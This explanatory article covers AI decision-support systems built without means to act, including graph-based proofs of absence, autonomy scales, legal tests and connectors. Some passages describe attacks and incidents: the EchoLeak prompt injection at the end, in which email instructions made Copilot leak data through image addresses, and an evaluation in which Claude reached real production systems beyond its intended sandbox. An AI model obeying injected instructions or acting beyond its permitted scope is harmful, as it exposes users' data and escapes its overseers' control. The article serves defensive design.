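# AI systems that can advise but not act: how decision-support tools are built without the means to act, and how that absence is proved

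## What it means for an AI system to be unable to act

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation for a decision that the person makes. Hospitals, industrial plants and lenders have used such software for decades. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past records, and some uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Designers can connect a system to the equipment or accounts that its advice concerns, so that it carries out its own recommendations. If they leave out every such connection, its output changes nothing in the world until a person acts on it.

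British family doctors use a calculator named QRISK to estimate how likely a patient is to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and then decide with the patient whether treatment makes sense. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the most common design of newer tools, in which the software calculates and recommends a course of treatment from electronic data, and the clinician talks to the patient before deciding whether to follow it.

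Industrial plants use similar software to choose settings. At a wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, a model recommends chlorine doses and the operators accept or decline them. Souradip Datta and Teresa Crisp, engineers at the consultancy Jacobs, report in Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* that the plant cut its disinfectant feed by 49 per cent and that operators followed nearly every recommendation. Those are the engineers' own figures. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae runs Desktop Underwriter, a program that assesses a loan application and returns a recommendation such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution", but the lender decides whether to make the loan.

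Datta and Crisp also write that such models do not run the plant autonomously. That describes only normal use. Whether a faulty model, or an intruder in control of the model's computer, could operate the chlorine pump depends on the equipment and software around the model.

An *operator* is a person with the authority to act on the system's advice. An *actuator* is anything that changes the world outside the model when something triggers it, such as a valve, a payment, a drug order, a database write or a sent message. A note to the operator doesn't count, because it is the advice itself, but a mail account that can also write to suppliers does. A *connector* is a software interface through which a model's output reaches another system, such as a tool, a plug-in, a client for another program's interface, or a display that loads remote content. A *route* is a path through networks and machines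 along which data can travel from the model to an actuator. A *credential* is a key, token, account or session that makes another system accept a command. To order a drug by itself, a model would typically need a connector to the prescribing software, a route from its own server to the hospital's, and a credential that the prescribing software accepts.

Industrial plants have a customary place for each of these parts. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, uses the Purdue Model, which arranges a plant's equipment in levels. Sensors and actuators sit at level 0, the controllers that drive them at level 1, and AI that recommends settings to operators at level 3. The guidance also distinguishes passive AI, whose recommendations go through the plant's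 existing procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which influences control directly. It warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. Placing an AI system at level 3 does not rule out a path from it to the lower levels.

### Telling the model, or leaving out the means

Suppose a designer does not want a model to change a chlorine setting. She can tell the model not to change it, or train it to refuse when asked. This is a *behavioural safeguard*, because it depends on how the model behaves. Alternatively, she can build the system so that nothing the model can reach changes the setting. This *structural guarantee* holds whatever the model outputs, because it depends on what the system lacks.

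Behavioural safeguards and structural guarantees require different evidence. Testers can try a behavioural safeguard against thousands of inputs and still miss the one that defeats it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition whose entrants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. That count doesn't give a failure rate, and those models have since had successors, but it shows why an engineer would hesitate to rely on a model's refusal to keep a chlorine pump safe. Checking a structural guarantee means inspecting cables, software and accounts, which is tedious but can be completed.

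Telling an AI system that it cannot act does not remove its ability to act, as an incident from 2026 illustrates. In July, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during tests of its hacking ability. The testers had asked it to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and their prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Claude had not broken a rule against going online; the prompt had described the network incorrectly.

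A *checked request* is a middle option between instructing a system not to act and giving it no means to act. The system submits a structured request for a change, and a separate component verifies it before anything happens. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a version in which the model picks an action from a finite list, a fixed program outside the model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter carries out allowed actions. Persuasive text cannot influence the program, and the paper claims a guarantee only about authorisation, not about the model's behaviour. However, a path from the model to the actuator still exists, so an error in the program's rules could let through an action that should have been denied.

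*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) calls confining AI to advice a dead end, because the human remains the bottleneck and the AI delivers only part of what it could. It also calls unrestrained action a dead end, because an error of reasoning then produces an act instead of bad advice. How much the bottleneck matters depends on the pace of the decisions. According to Datta and Crisp, the software at a plant in Wilmington, Delaware, sends eight recommendations a day, timed to the operators' rounds. A person can keep up with that but not with card payments, where the case for advice-only design is much weaker.

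### What you don't have, can't leak

Chemical engineers worked out the reasoning behind structural guarantees long before anybody applied it to AI. Chemical plants usually accepted large stocks of flammable and toxic material and added equipment to control them. In a 1977 lecture entitled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large stocks at all. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he traces the systematic study of this question to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, where hot, flammable liquid leaked from a plant that held it under pressure. One of his examples is a waterworks that adjusts the acidity of drinking water. It can add too much sulphuric acid, but it cannot overdose the water with carbon dioxide, because the excess will not dissolve.

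Dennis Hendershot, writing in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sorts safety measures into four groups. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as a strong vessel wall, work without anything switching on. Active measures, such as sprinklers, have to operate, and procedural measures depend on people following rules. Kletz stresses the difference between inherent and passive measures. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn needs no insulation. A firewall rule that blocks a model's traffic is rather like the insulation, while having no cable to carry that traffic is closer to using a material that does not burn.

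CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American public health agency, similarly ranks workplace safety measures, from elimination through substitution, engineering controls and administrative controls to personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they need little human effort, while work rules and protective gear need continual effort from workers and supervisors. International product-safety standards use a shorter order, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* applies to AI: inherently safe design, then guards, then information for use. The assumption is that built-in measures tend to stay effective, guards can fail, and people may not follow instructions.

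It is less obvious what counts as a built-in safety measure for an AI model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares filtering the training data, so that a model never learns dangerous things, to inherently safe design, but reports that such filtering is costly and error-prone. Removing a model's means of acting is easier, because nobody has to know what the model has learned. It is also neglected, if the paper is right that AI research pays too little attention to designs that have no points of hazard.

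Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, because safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and incentives. Hendershot notes that a chemical process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that a change that removes one hazard may increase another. A claim that a model cannot act therefore has to specify which actuators it covers and include the people in that arrangement.

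### The guarantee as a statement about a graph

An engineer can make the claim exact by drawing the system as a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with arrows (edges) between them. Every component gets a node: the model, the servers, the programs, the screens, the machines and the people. An arrow runs from one component to another if something the first puts out can change what the second does or holds. Call the graph G, the model M, the set of actuators A and the set of operators H. Now delete the operators, together with every arrow into or out of them. The guarantee is then:

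> In the graph without H, no path leads from M to any member of A.

In symbols, Reach(M, G − H) ∩ A = ∅, where Reach(M, G − H) is the set of nodes reachable from M by following arrows after the operators, H, are deleted. Equivalently, every path from the model to an actuator passes through an operator.

Checking this on paper is quick. A reviewer marks every node that can be reached from M by following the arrows, and if no actuator is marked, the claim holds for that graph. Nearly all the difficulty is in drawing the graph correctly, because a graph that omits one cable can pass the check even if that cable connects M to an actuator. This is why *verified absence* is required, meaning that inspection, proof or test has shown the absence in the deployed system and not only in its design documents.

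An arrow stands for what can pass, whether or not it ever does. The claim therefore covers every possible output of the model, including output that an attacker has composed, and needs no assumption about the model's training. Arrows towards the model do no harm in themselves. STPA, a hazard analysis method that also draws systems as control loops, distinguishes between the two directions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines a control action as a command or signal that a controller sends to influence a process, while feedback runs from the process to the controller. An adviser may receive any amount of feedback but must have no way to issue a control action.

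The set H contains only people with authority to act on the advice. Suppose a contractor without that authority can see the model's screen and log in to the chlorine controller. He stays in the graph when the operators are removed, so a path still runs through him from the model to the controller. The set A must include protective equipment, since a model that could disable an alarm would be dangerous even if it couldn't operate a valve. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the usual precaution, in which the AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the operators, while a conventional and independent system handles emergency shutdown.

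An AI system that is unable to act must also rely on an operator to carry out its advice, not just to approve it. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. In the first pilot, the assistant can read measurements and alarm histories but cannot execute any control action. Later, it is to propose commands, which an operator confirms on a panel and software checks before running. Confirmation is a real safeguard, but as described, the operator would only release the command, and software would carry it from the assistant to the equipment. That software connection would exist even without the operator, although the confirmation requirement would block its use.

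*Never the Number* (2026) states a related rule in words: a component that can fabricate may influence which action somebody proposes, but never which action takes place. The paper offers this as a hypothesis because its system returned figures and did not act. Read literally, the rule is too strict for any adviser, because an operator who accepts a recommendation lets it influence what happens. Deleting H still allows a recommendation to influence what happens, but only when an operator accepts it.

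The guarantee does not ensure that the advice is right or that people will judge it well. They may misjudge it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence.

### An invented example: chlorine at a water works

Operators of small drinking-water plants choose a chlorine dose that will leave enough free chlorine in the water after disinfection. They must often estimate this dose, according to NSF's *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment*. In a hypothetical example, a plant has bought a model to help. The model runs on its own server, reads sensor data and recommends a dose. An operator sets the dose at a separate control panel.

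| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors (flow, temperature, cloudiness, free chlorine) | Plant controller | Live readings |
| Plant controller | Data store | A record of the readings and the current dose |
| Data store | Model (M) | A copy of that record, every minute |
| Model (M) | Advice screen | A recommended dose, as plain text |
| Advice screen | Operator (H) | The recommendation |
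| Plant controller | Control panel | Live readings and the current dose |
| Control panel | Operator (H) | The same readings, independently of the model |
| Operator (H) | Control panel | A new dose, typed under the operator's own login |
| Control panel | Plant controller | The new setting |
| Plant controller | Chlorine pump | Pump speed |
| Chlorine pump | Sensors | Chlorinated water |

The set A has two members, the chlorine pump and the plant controller, because writing to the controller's stored dose changes what the pump does. A path runs from the model to the advice screen, the operator, the control panel, the controller and the pump. If the operator is removed from the graph, the path ends at the advice screen. If the dose is 1.6 milligrams per litre and rain has made the river cloudy, the model might recommend 2.1, and the operator may type 2.1, type 1.9 or leave the setting alone.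 If a fault makes the model output 210, the screen shows 210 and the pump keeps dosing at 1.6.

The model at the works cannot act on the controller for three reasons. Its software has no connector to the controller, so it cannot send the controller a command. The network has no route from the model's server to the controller, so a command from that server would not arrive. The model also has no credential for the controller, so the controller would reject any command that did arrive.

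Removing one link is enough to break any single path from the model to the controller, but a system has many paths, and removing one kind of link can leave some of them intact. If the works removes only the connector, an intruder on the model's server can install another. If it removes only the direct route, there may still be a route through the data store, because an ordinary database connection carries traffic in both directions. If it withholds only the credential, the model's output may still reach the controller through another program that has one. For example, an engineer tired of retyping doses might write a script that copies the number from the advice screen into the controller every ten minutes, under the script's own account. The model would then set the chlorine dose, even though nobody had altered it or given it a password.

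## Where advice ends and action begins

In the hypothetical water works, the engineer's script turned an adviser into a controller. People who classify AI systems draw the line between advising and acting in two ways. Engineers mostly use the *execution test*, under which a system advises if a person has to carry out its recommendation and acts if software does. Courts and regulators more often use the *influence test*, which is based on how far the outcome depends on the system's output, whoever carries it out. The same system can count as an adviser under one test and an actor under the other.

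### Who carries out the recommendation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, is the standard engineering account. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At the water works, sensors gather the readings, the model forecasts how much chlorine will remain and picks a dose, and a person enters the dose at the control panel. The advisory software has taken over most of the first three stages and none of the fourth. A system's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it can act, since even a timer that analyses nothing can open a valve at six every morning.

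*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises a finer scale, also named after Sheridan, with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the software offers courses of action, narrowed to a single suggestion at level 4, but the person still decides. These first four levels differ only in how much choosing they leave to the person. The software first acts at level 5, where it executes its own suggestion if the user approves. At level 6 it executes unless the user vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 10 it acts without informing anybody.

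Nuclear regulators have a coarser scale. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sorts possible uses of AI at commercial nuclear plants into five levels:

- Level 0: the plant uses no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
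- Level 2, collaboration: algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: algorithms make such decisions and conduct operations while a person oversees them.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: the algorithm runs the operation without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The execution test separates Level 2 from Level 3. Levels 1 and 2 differ in what is at stake, not in who acts. Level 1 includes business process automation, so a program that reorders office supplies by itself could sit there, below a program that only recommends a valve setting. A low level therefore doesn't prove that a system cannot act. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and expects that higher ones may need more regulatory scrutiny. Matt Dennis of the NRC presented the same table at a public workshop. His slides, *AI Characteristics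 for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), list autonomy as only one of eight characteristics that might bear on a review, along with safety significance, security and explainability.

The NRC does not object to machines that act. Reactor protection systems already act automatically when a reading crosses a defined limit. The agency calls this automation because the rule exists in advance and an engineer can read it. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does, so an engineer cannot simply look up the rule.

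A confirm button fits neither Level 2 nor Level 3. At Level 2 a person both vets the recommendation and carries it out, and at Level 3 the machine decides. With a confirm button the person decides and the machine carries it out. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, give this arrangement a level of its own. Their article, a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research with a publication date in November 2026, grades clinical AI from A0 to A4:

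- A0, informational support: the system supplies information.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends something, and the clinician does the rest.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares an order that software can execute, and a clinician authorises its release.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it executes within set bounds, without a clinician's authorisation for the case at hand.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it manages care by itself and can adapt the scope of what it does.

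Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who reads "consider 5 milligrams" still has to open the ordering program and write the order. At A2, the order already exists, and her approval releases it. That approval must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3, where the system can act without such approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously.

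Liu and Liu assign a level to each pair of task and action within a workflow rather than to a product. One hospital assistant might be at A1 for drug doses and at A3 for appointment reminders. A manufacturer's statement that its product is "advisory" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the task. They write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and they do not treat higher levels as a goal. The scale is still a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors would give the same system the same level, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of this.

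A structural guarantee requires the line to fall between A1 and A2, because a system at A2 has a software path to the equipment, like the later stage of the detector assistant at CERN. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* draws its line in a similar place. Its "advisory" level requires a clinician's explicit approval and excludes independent execution and automated changes to other systems.

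### A traffic light with "decision support"

A system's name does not settle whether it only advises or also acts. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) proposes a way to run traffic lights with a language model. The paper's full title ends with "Safety-Constrained Decision Support", and its text repeatedly describes the model as a decision-support module, not a direct controller.

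Every ten seconds, the system reads the queues, waiting times and current signal at a junction. A forecasting network uses the last 120 seconds of readings to predict the next 60. An ordinary program then scores each possible green phase by the predicted demand and proposes the highest-scoring one. If queues or waiting times have jumped, or if the two best phases score almost the same, a language model reviews the proposal. The model can accept, reject or adjust the proposal, and it writes a diagnosis and an explanation. In the paper's worked example, the north–south road has had a green light for 25 seconds and the model recommends ten more.

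A safety filter compares the recommendation with fixed rules. A green light must last between 10 and 45 seconds, a yellow light must last 3 seconds, and other rules protect pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The filter accepts a recommendation that satisfies the rules. Otherwise it changes the recommendation to the nearest permitted action or uses the ordinary program's proposal. The system then carries out the resulting action.

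None of the ten steps in the paper's algorithm involves a person. Human operators read the explanations, which are supposed to help them trust the system. If a reviewer deletes every person from the graph, the path from the language model through the filter to the signal remains intact. On the scale from A0 to A4, the system is closest to A3, bounded delegated action.

The filter limits what the language model can do by checking its requests, but any recommendation that follows the rules takes effect. A model that kept giving one road 45 seconds and the other 10 would satisfy every timing rule in the paper, while drivers on the second road would be left waiting. Shi uses "decision support" to mean that the language model sits above a conventional controller and does not replace it. Those two designs do differ, but a person does not make the decision in either one.

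Shi's system has also never run a real traffic light. The set-up uses SUMO, a traffic simulator, with a single four-way junction. The paper calls its results illustrative and says that actual simulation outputs should replace them, so the reported rate of zero rule violations after filtering is no evidence that the filter works. The paper does describe the design clearly enough to classify it.

Similarly, in medicine, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose "autonomous decision support" in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. Their algorithm would act alone on some patient cases, which it would select by defined criteria, and assist a clinician with the others. Because the term covers both acting and advising, a hospital that bought such a system would have to find out in which cases it acted alone.

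### How far the outcome depends on the output

Lawyers have a reason to look beyond who carries out a decision. A person turned down by a bank gains little from having an employee sign the refusal if the employee only copied what a computer had produced.

The leading European case began with such a refusal. A lender denied a loan to a German applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculates a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay, assuming that people with similar characteristics behave similarly. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind her score and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also appealed, in effect, to the execution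 test by pointing out that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

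The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the third condition, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role and the lender draws strongly on it.

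The Court also had a practical reason for treating the score itself as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the credit agency, because the agency would have decided nothing. She could not get one from the bank either, because banks generally do not know how the agency arrives at its scores. Under the Court's reading, the agency may produce such a score only if an exception applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented.

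The case was decided by how banks used SCHUFA's score, which no inspection of SCHUFA's computers could have revealed. If a bank treated the score as one consideration among many, the same score from the same software might not count as a decision. The result of the influence test can therefore change for a supplier because its customers have changed how they use its product.

American law on medical software takes a different approach, in which the clinician's opportunity to check the advice matters more than how often she follows it. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the rules for devices. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets it. The agency issued this version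 on 29 January 2026 to replace one from 6 January, and the guidance is not binding. Software has to meet four criteria to escape the definition:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
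4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

None of these criteria depends on whether the software can carry out an action. A program that analyses a scan and prints a note fails the first criterion, and the FDA can regulate it as a device even if it isn't connected to any other machine.

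Under the third criterion, software may inform a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it. The FDA holds that a program fails this criterion if it gives one specific output or directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease, much as QRISK does. The same predictor would remain a regulated device if it forecast an event within the next 24 hours.

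The fourth criterion comes closest to the influence test. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated. An article in the National Law Review adds that the professional should see relevant facts about the patient, including what is not known.

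Under the same criterion, the FDA holds that a professional cannot independently review a recommendation if the decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical", so developers still have to guess where it applies. Another article in the National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible.

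The statute refers to what the software is for. On that wording, a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it does not by herself turn an exempt program into a device, and a designer benefits from making checks possible. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead looked at what lenders actually did, so under its approach the result depends on whether anybody departs from the advice.

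The EU's AI Act states the influence test most directly. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including the assessment of creditworthiness and safety components in the supply of water, and systems for those uses normally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do one of four kinds of work:

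- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it would be of no use for a credit score like SCHUFA's.

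The word "preparatory" could mislead a developer. The argument that a score only prepares somebody else's decision failed in the SCHUFA case, yet the AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks. Its recitals give file handling and translating documents as examples. Those tasks are very different from recommending the outcome itself, as a dose adviser does. A chlorine adviser whose failure could endanger health might well be a safety component in the water supply, and would then have difficulty qualifying for exemption under any of the four headings.

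The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the uses in Annex III, so it is the relevant one for Article 6(3). The second applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### The chlorine adviser in five configurations

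The adviser at the invented water works can deliver its recommendation, to raise the chlorine dose from 1.6 to 2.1 milligrams per litre, in several ways. The table compares the designs using scales for reactors and hospitals and the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment and the FDA. It applies these to a water works by analogy and does not give legal classifications.

| Configuration | How the new dose reaches the pump | Level on each scale | Execution test | Influence test |
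|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written note: "Raise the dose to 2.1", with reasons | The operator types a dose | Sheridan 4; NRC 2; Liu and Liu A1 | Advice | Depends on whether the operator checks the note and departs from it |
| Ranked list: 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6, each with a forecast | The operator chooses a dose and types it | Sheridan 2 or 3; NRC 2; Liu and Liu A1 | Advice | Depends on whether the operator looks beyond the top entry |
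| Pre-filled command with a confirm button | The operator presses the button and software sends 2.1 | Sheridan 5; NRC between 2 and 3; Liu and Liu A2 | Action | Depends on whether the operator checks and changes the command |
| Command with a 60-second veto | Software sends 2.1 unless the operator stops it | Sheridan 6; NRC 3; Liu and Liu A3 | Action | Action |
| Direct control | Software sends 2.1 at once | Sheridan 7 to 10; NRC 3 or 4; Liu and Liu A3 or A4 | Action | Action |

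Under the execution test, the note and the ranked list are advice because the system only displays them on a screen. A pre-filled command with a confirm button counts as action because it needs a software link from the model to the control panel, and a defect in the panel or an intruder could release the command before the operator confirms it.

If a fault makes the model output 210 instead of 2.1, the chance of catching it depends on the design. An operator who reads the note would have to type 210 herself, and would probably notice the error. With the confirm button, she only has to press once, perhaps while thinking about something else. With the 60-second veto, the software sends 210 to the controller if she is out on her rounds. Unless the controller itself rejects such a dose, the pump will try to deliver it.

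The influence test gives a less clear result, and the written note is the hardest case. If the operator typed in the recommended dose 99 times out of 100, the model's output would play a determining role under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, even though the model cannot control the pump. The figure is invented but plausible, since the operators at the Pima County plant followed nearly every recommendation.

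Operators who accept nearly every recommendation may have stopped checking, or they may check every time and find that the advice is good. A count of accepted recommendations cannot distinguish the two. The FDA's approach helps somewhat, because it depends on whether a person could check the advice. The operator at the water works can, because the control panel shows her the live readings independently of the model and she has more than a minute to think. By that standard the note remains advice even if she follows it every day. Her response to a wrong note would be better evidence of whether she checks, and researchers have measured such responses in experiments on automation bias.

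A ranked list sits lower on Sheridan's scale than a single suggestion and avoids the FDA's objection to software that gives one specific directive, but the model still chooses which doses go on the list. If the right dose is 2.4 and the list stops at 2.1, an operator who only picks from the list will get it wrong. If she always takes the top entry, the list influences the outcome exactly as much as the note would.

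With the confirm button, the two tests can disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that out of 100 pre-filled commands, the operator changes 25, rejects 15 and confirms 60. The dose depends on the model much less than it did with the note, which she followed 99 times. But this model has a software path to the pump, and the model that wrote the note had none. An engineer worried about faults and intruders would prefer the note, while a lawyer worried about unexamined decisions might prefer the confirm button, provided the operator kept using it this way.

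*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies of such systems, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself show that the reviewer had meaningful authority over the decision. The reviewer also needs enough information, time, competence and independence, and a practical way to interrupt the process. Similarly, a required button press guarantees only that somebody pressed the button, so Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be informed as well as explicit.

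By each of the tests, a system with a 60-second veto is acting rather than advising. The software treats silence as consent, so nobody authorises the individual dose, and the system has crossed the delegation boundary between A2 and A3. A minute is also too short for an operator to notice the command, compare it with the readings and work out an alternative, especially if she is not at the screen. An attentive operator might veto many commands, but the model sets the dose whenever she is away. Compared with direct control, the design adds only a minute in which somebody might intervene.

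Some software acts without influencing the decision. Suppose the works has a program that sorts each day's readings into archive folders. It acts under the execution test because it writes to a database, but it has no effect on the chlorine dose and resembles the narrow procedural tasks that Article 6(3) exempts. A regulator could reasonably ignore it, but an engineer could not, because an account that can write to one database may be able to write to another.

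A reviewer can settle the execution test by inspecting the system, and the result stays the same until somebody changes the system. But the result is also the same whether the operator is careful or careless. The influence test picks up that difference, which matters a great deal to a patient or a loan applicant. However, no designer can guarantee its result in advance, since it may change when a new shift starts or when staff become busier. To apply the influence test, the works would need records of what the model recommended, what the operator entered and what the readings showed at the time.

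A system can therefore pass the execution test and fail the influence test, and no change to the machine alone will prevent this. Even if SCHUFA had proved that its computers had no means of refusing anyone a loan, the Court would have reached the same conclusion, because the banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

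## Connectors: what the model's output can reach

To apply the execution test, an inspector has to follow the model's output from the model to the last program, machine or person that receives it. Connectors are the first part of that path. Developers install some of them deliberately, as tools for the model. Others come with a display, a log or a mail system, and the people who set those up may never have realized they were adding connectors.

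### How a tool call works

A language model receives text and produces text. When a chatbot books a meeting, the model only writes a request in an agreed format, and another program carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude models run nothing by themselves, and that either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation.

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a question and descriptions of the tools it could call. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs that tool's code with those inputs. It then sends the result back to the model with the earlier messages, and the model writes its answer.

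Suppose the developers of a chlorine adviser had given it a tool called "set_dose". To raise the dose, the model would output that name and the number 2.1, and code in the application would send 2.1 to the plant controller. Without that code, the model could output the same characters and the dose would not change. Models produce only text whether or not they have tools, but when a model has a tool, a program treats some of that text as a command.

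Removing a tool therefore means removing the code that carries out the call. If a developer deletes only the tool's description, the description no longer appears in the model's input, but the code may still run if it receives a call with the right name. The code may also be outside the customer's application. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in that application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's servers. Customers who find no tool code in their own application still have to check which server tools their requests switch on.

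Many applications get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A supplier runs a "server" that offers tools, and a "client" in the application fetches the list of tools and passes on the model's calls. The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, which found that tools directly modifying outside systems rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

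### What else reads the text

A system with no tools still sends its text somewhere, and whatever reads the text may act on it. For example, a help desk might set its ticketing software to open a ticket and send a message from the software's own account whenever an assistant's reply contains the word "urgent". The model can then trigger a message even though it has no mail tool or mail account.

Files are harder to trace, because the programmers who build a tool often don't know which other programs open the files it writes. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula. A nightly import may load every file in a folder into a database.

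The reader can also be a second AI system, because some companies pass one model's summary to another model that has tools. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns in a post about tool labels that language models follow instructions in the material they read and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. If the first model's summary contains "cancel the order", the second model may cancel it. The first model can then act through the second one's tools, although its own developers gave it none.

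Output stored in logs or memory can take effect later. An assistant may save notes for later conversations, and if its developers give it tools in the meantime, the notes it wrote when it could only advise become input to a system that can act. A log may go unread for months until the company buys software that scans logs and responds to what it finds.

The network devices that carry a message may also read part of it. The MCP specification lets a supplier mark certain tool inputs to be copied into the message's header, where these devices can read them and use them to route the request. The graph G includes an arrow from the model to each device that can read these inputs, and the search for actuators continues from there.

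### EchoLeak and the display as a connector

A display becomes a connector when it interprets text as well as showing it. Many chat windows turn certain characters into headings, links and images. To show an image stored elsewhere, the window has to request it from another computer, and the address in that request can contain information. If the model writes the address, its output determines what the request contains.

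In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. The vulnerability is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could not send email by itself. However, an outsider could send an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot, and these could affect its answer when the employee later asked about something else. Displaying that answer was enough to send confidential data to the outsider, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

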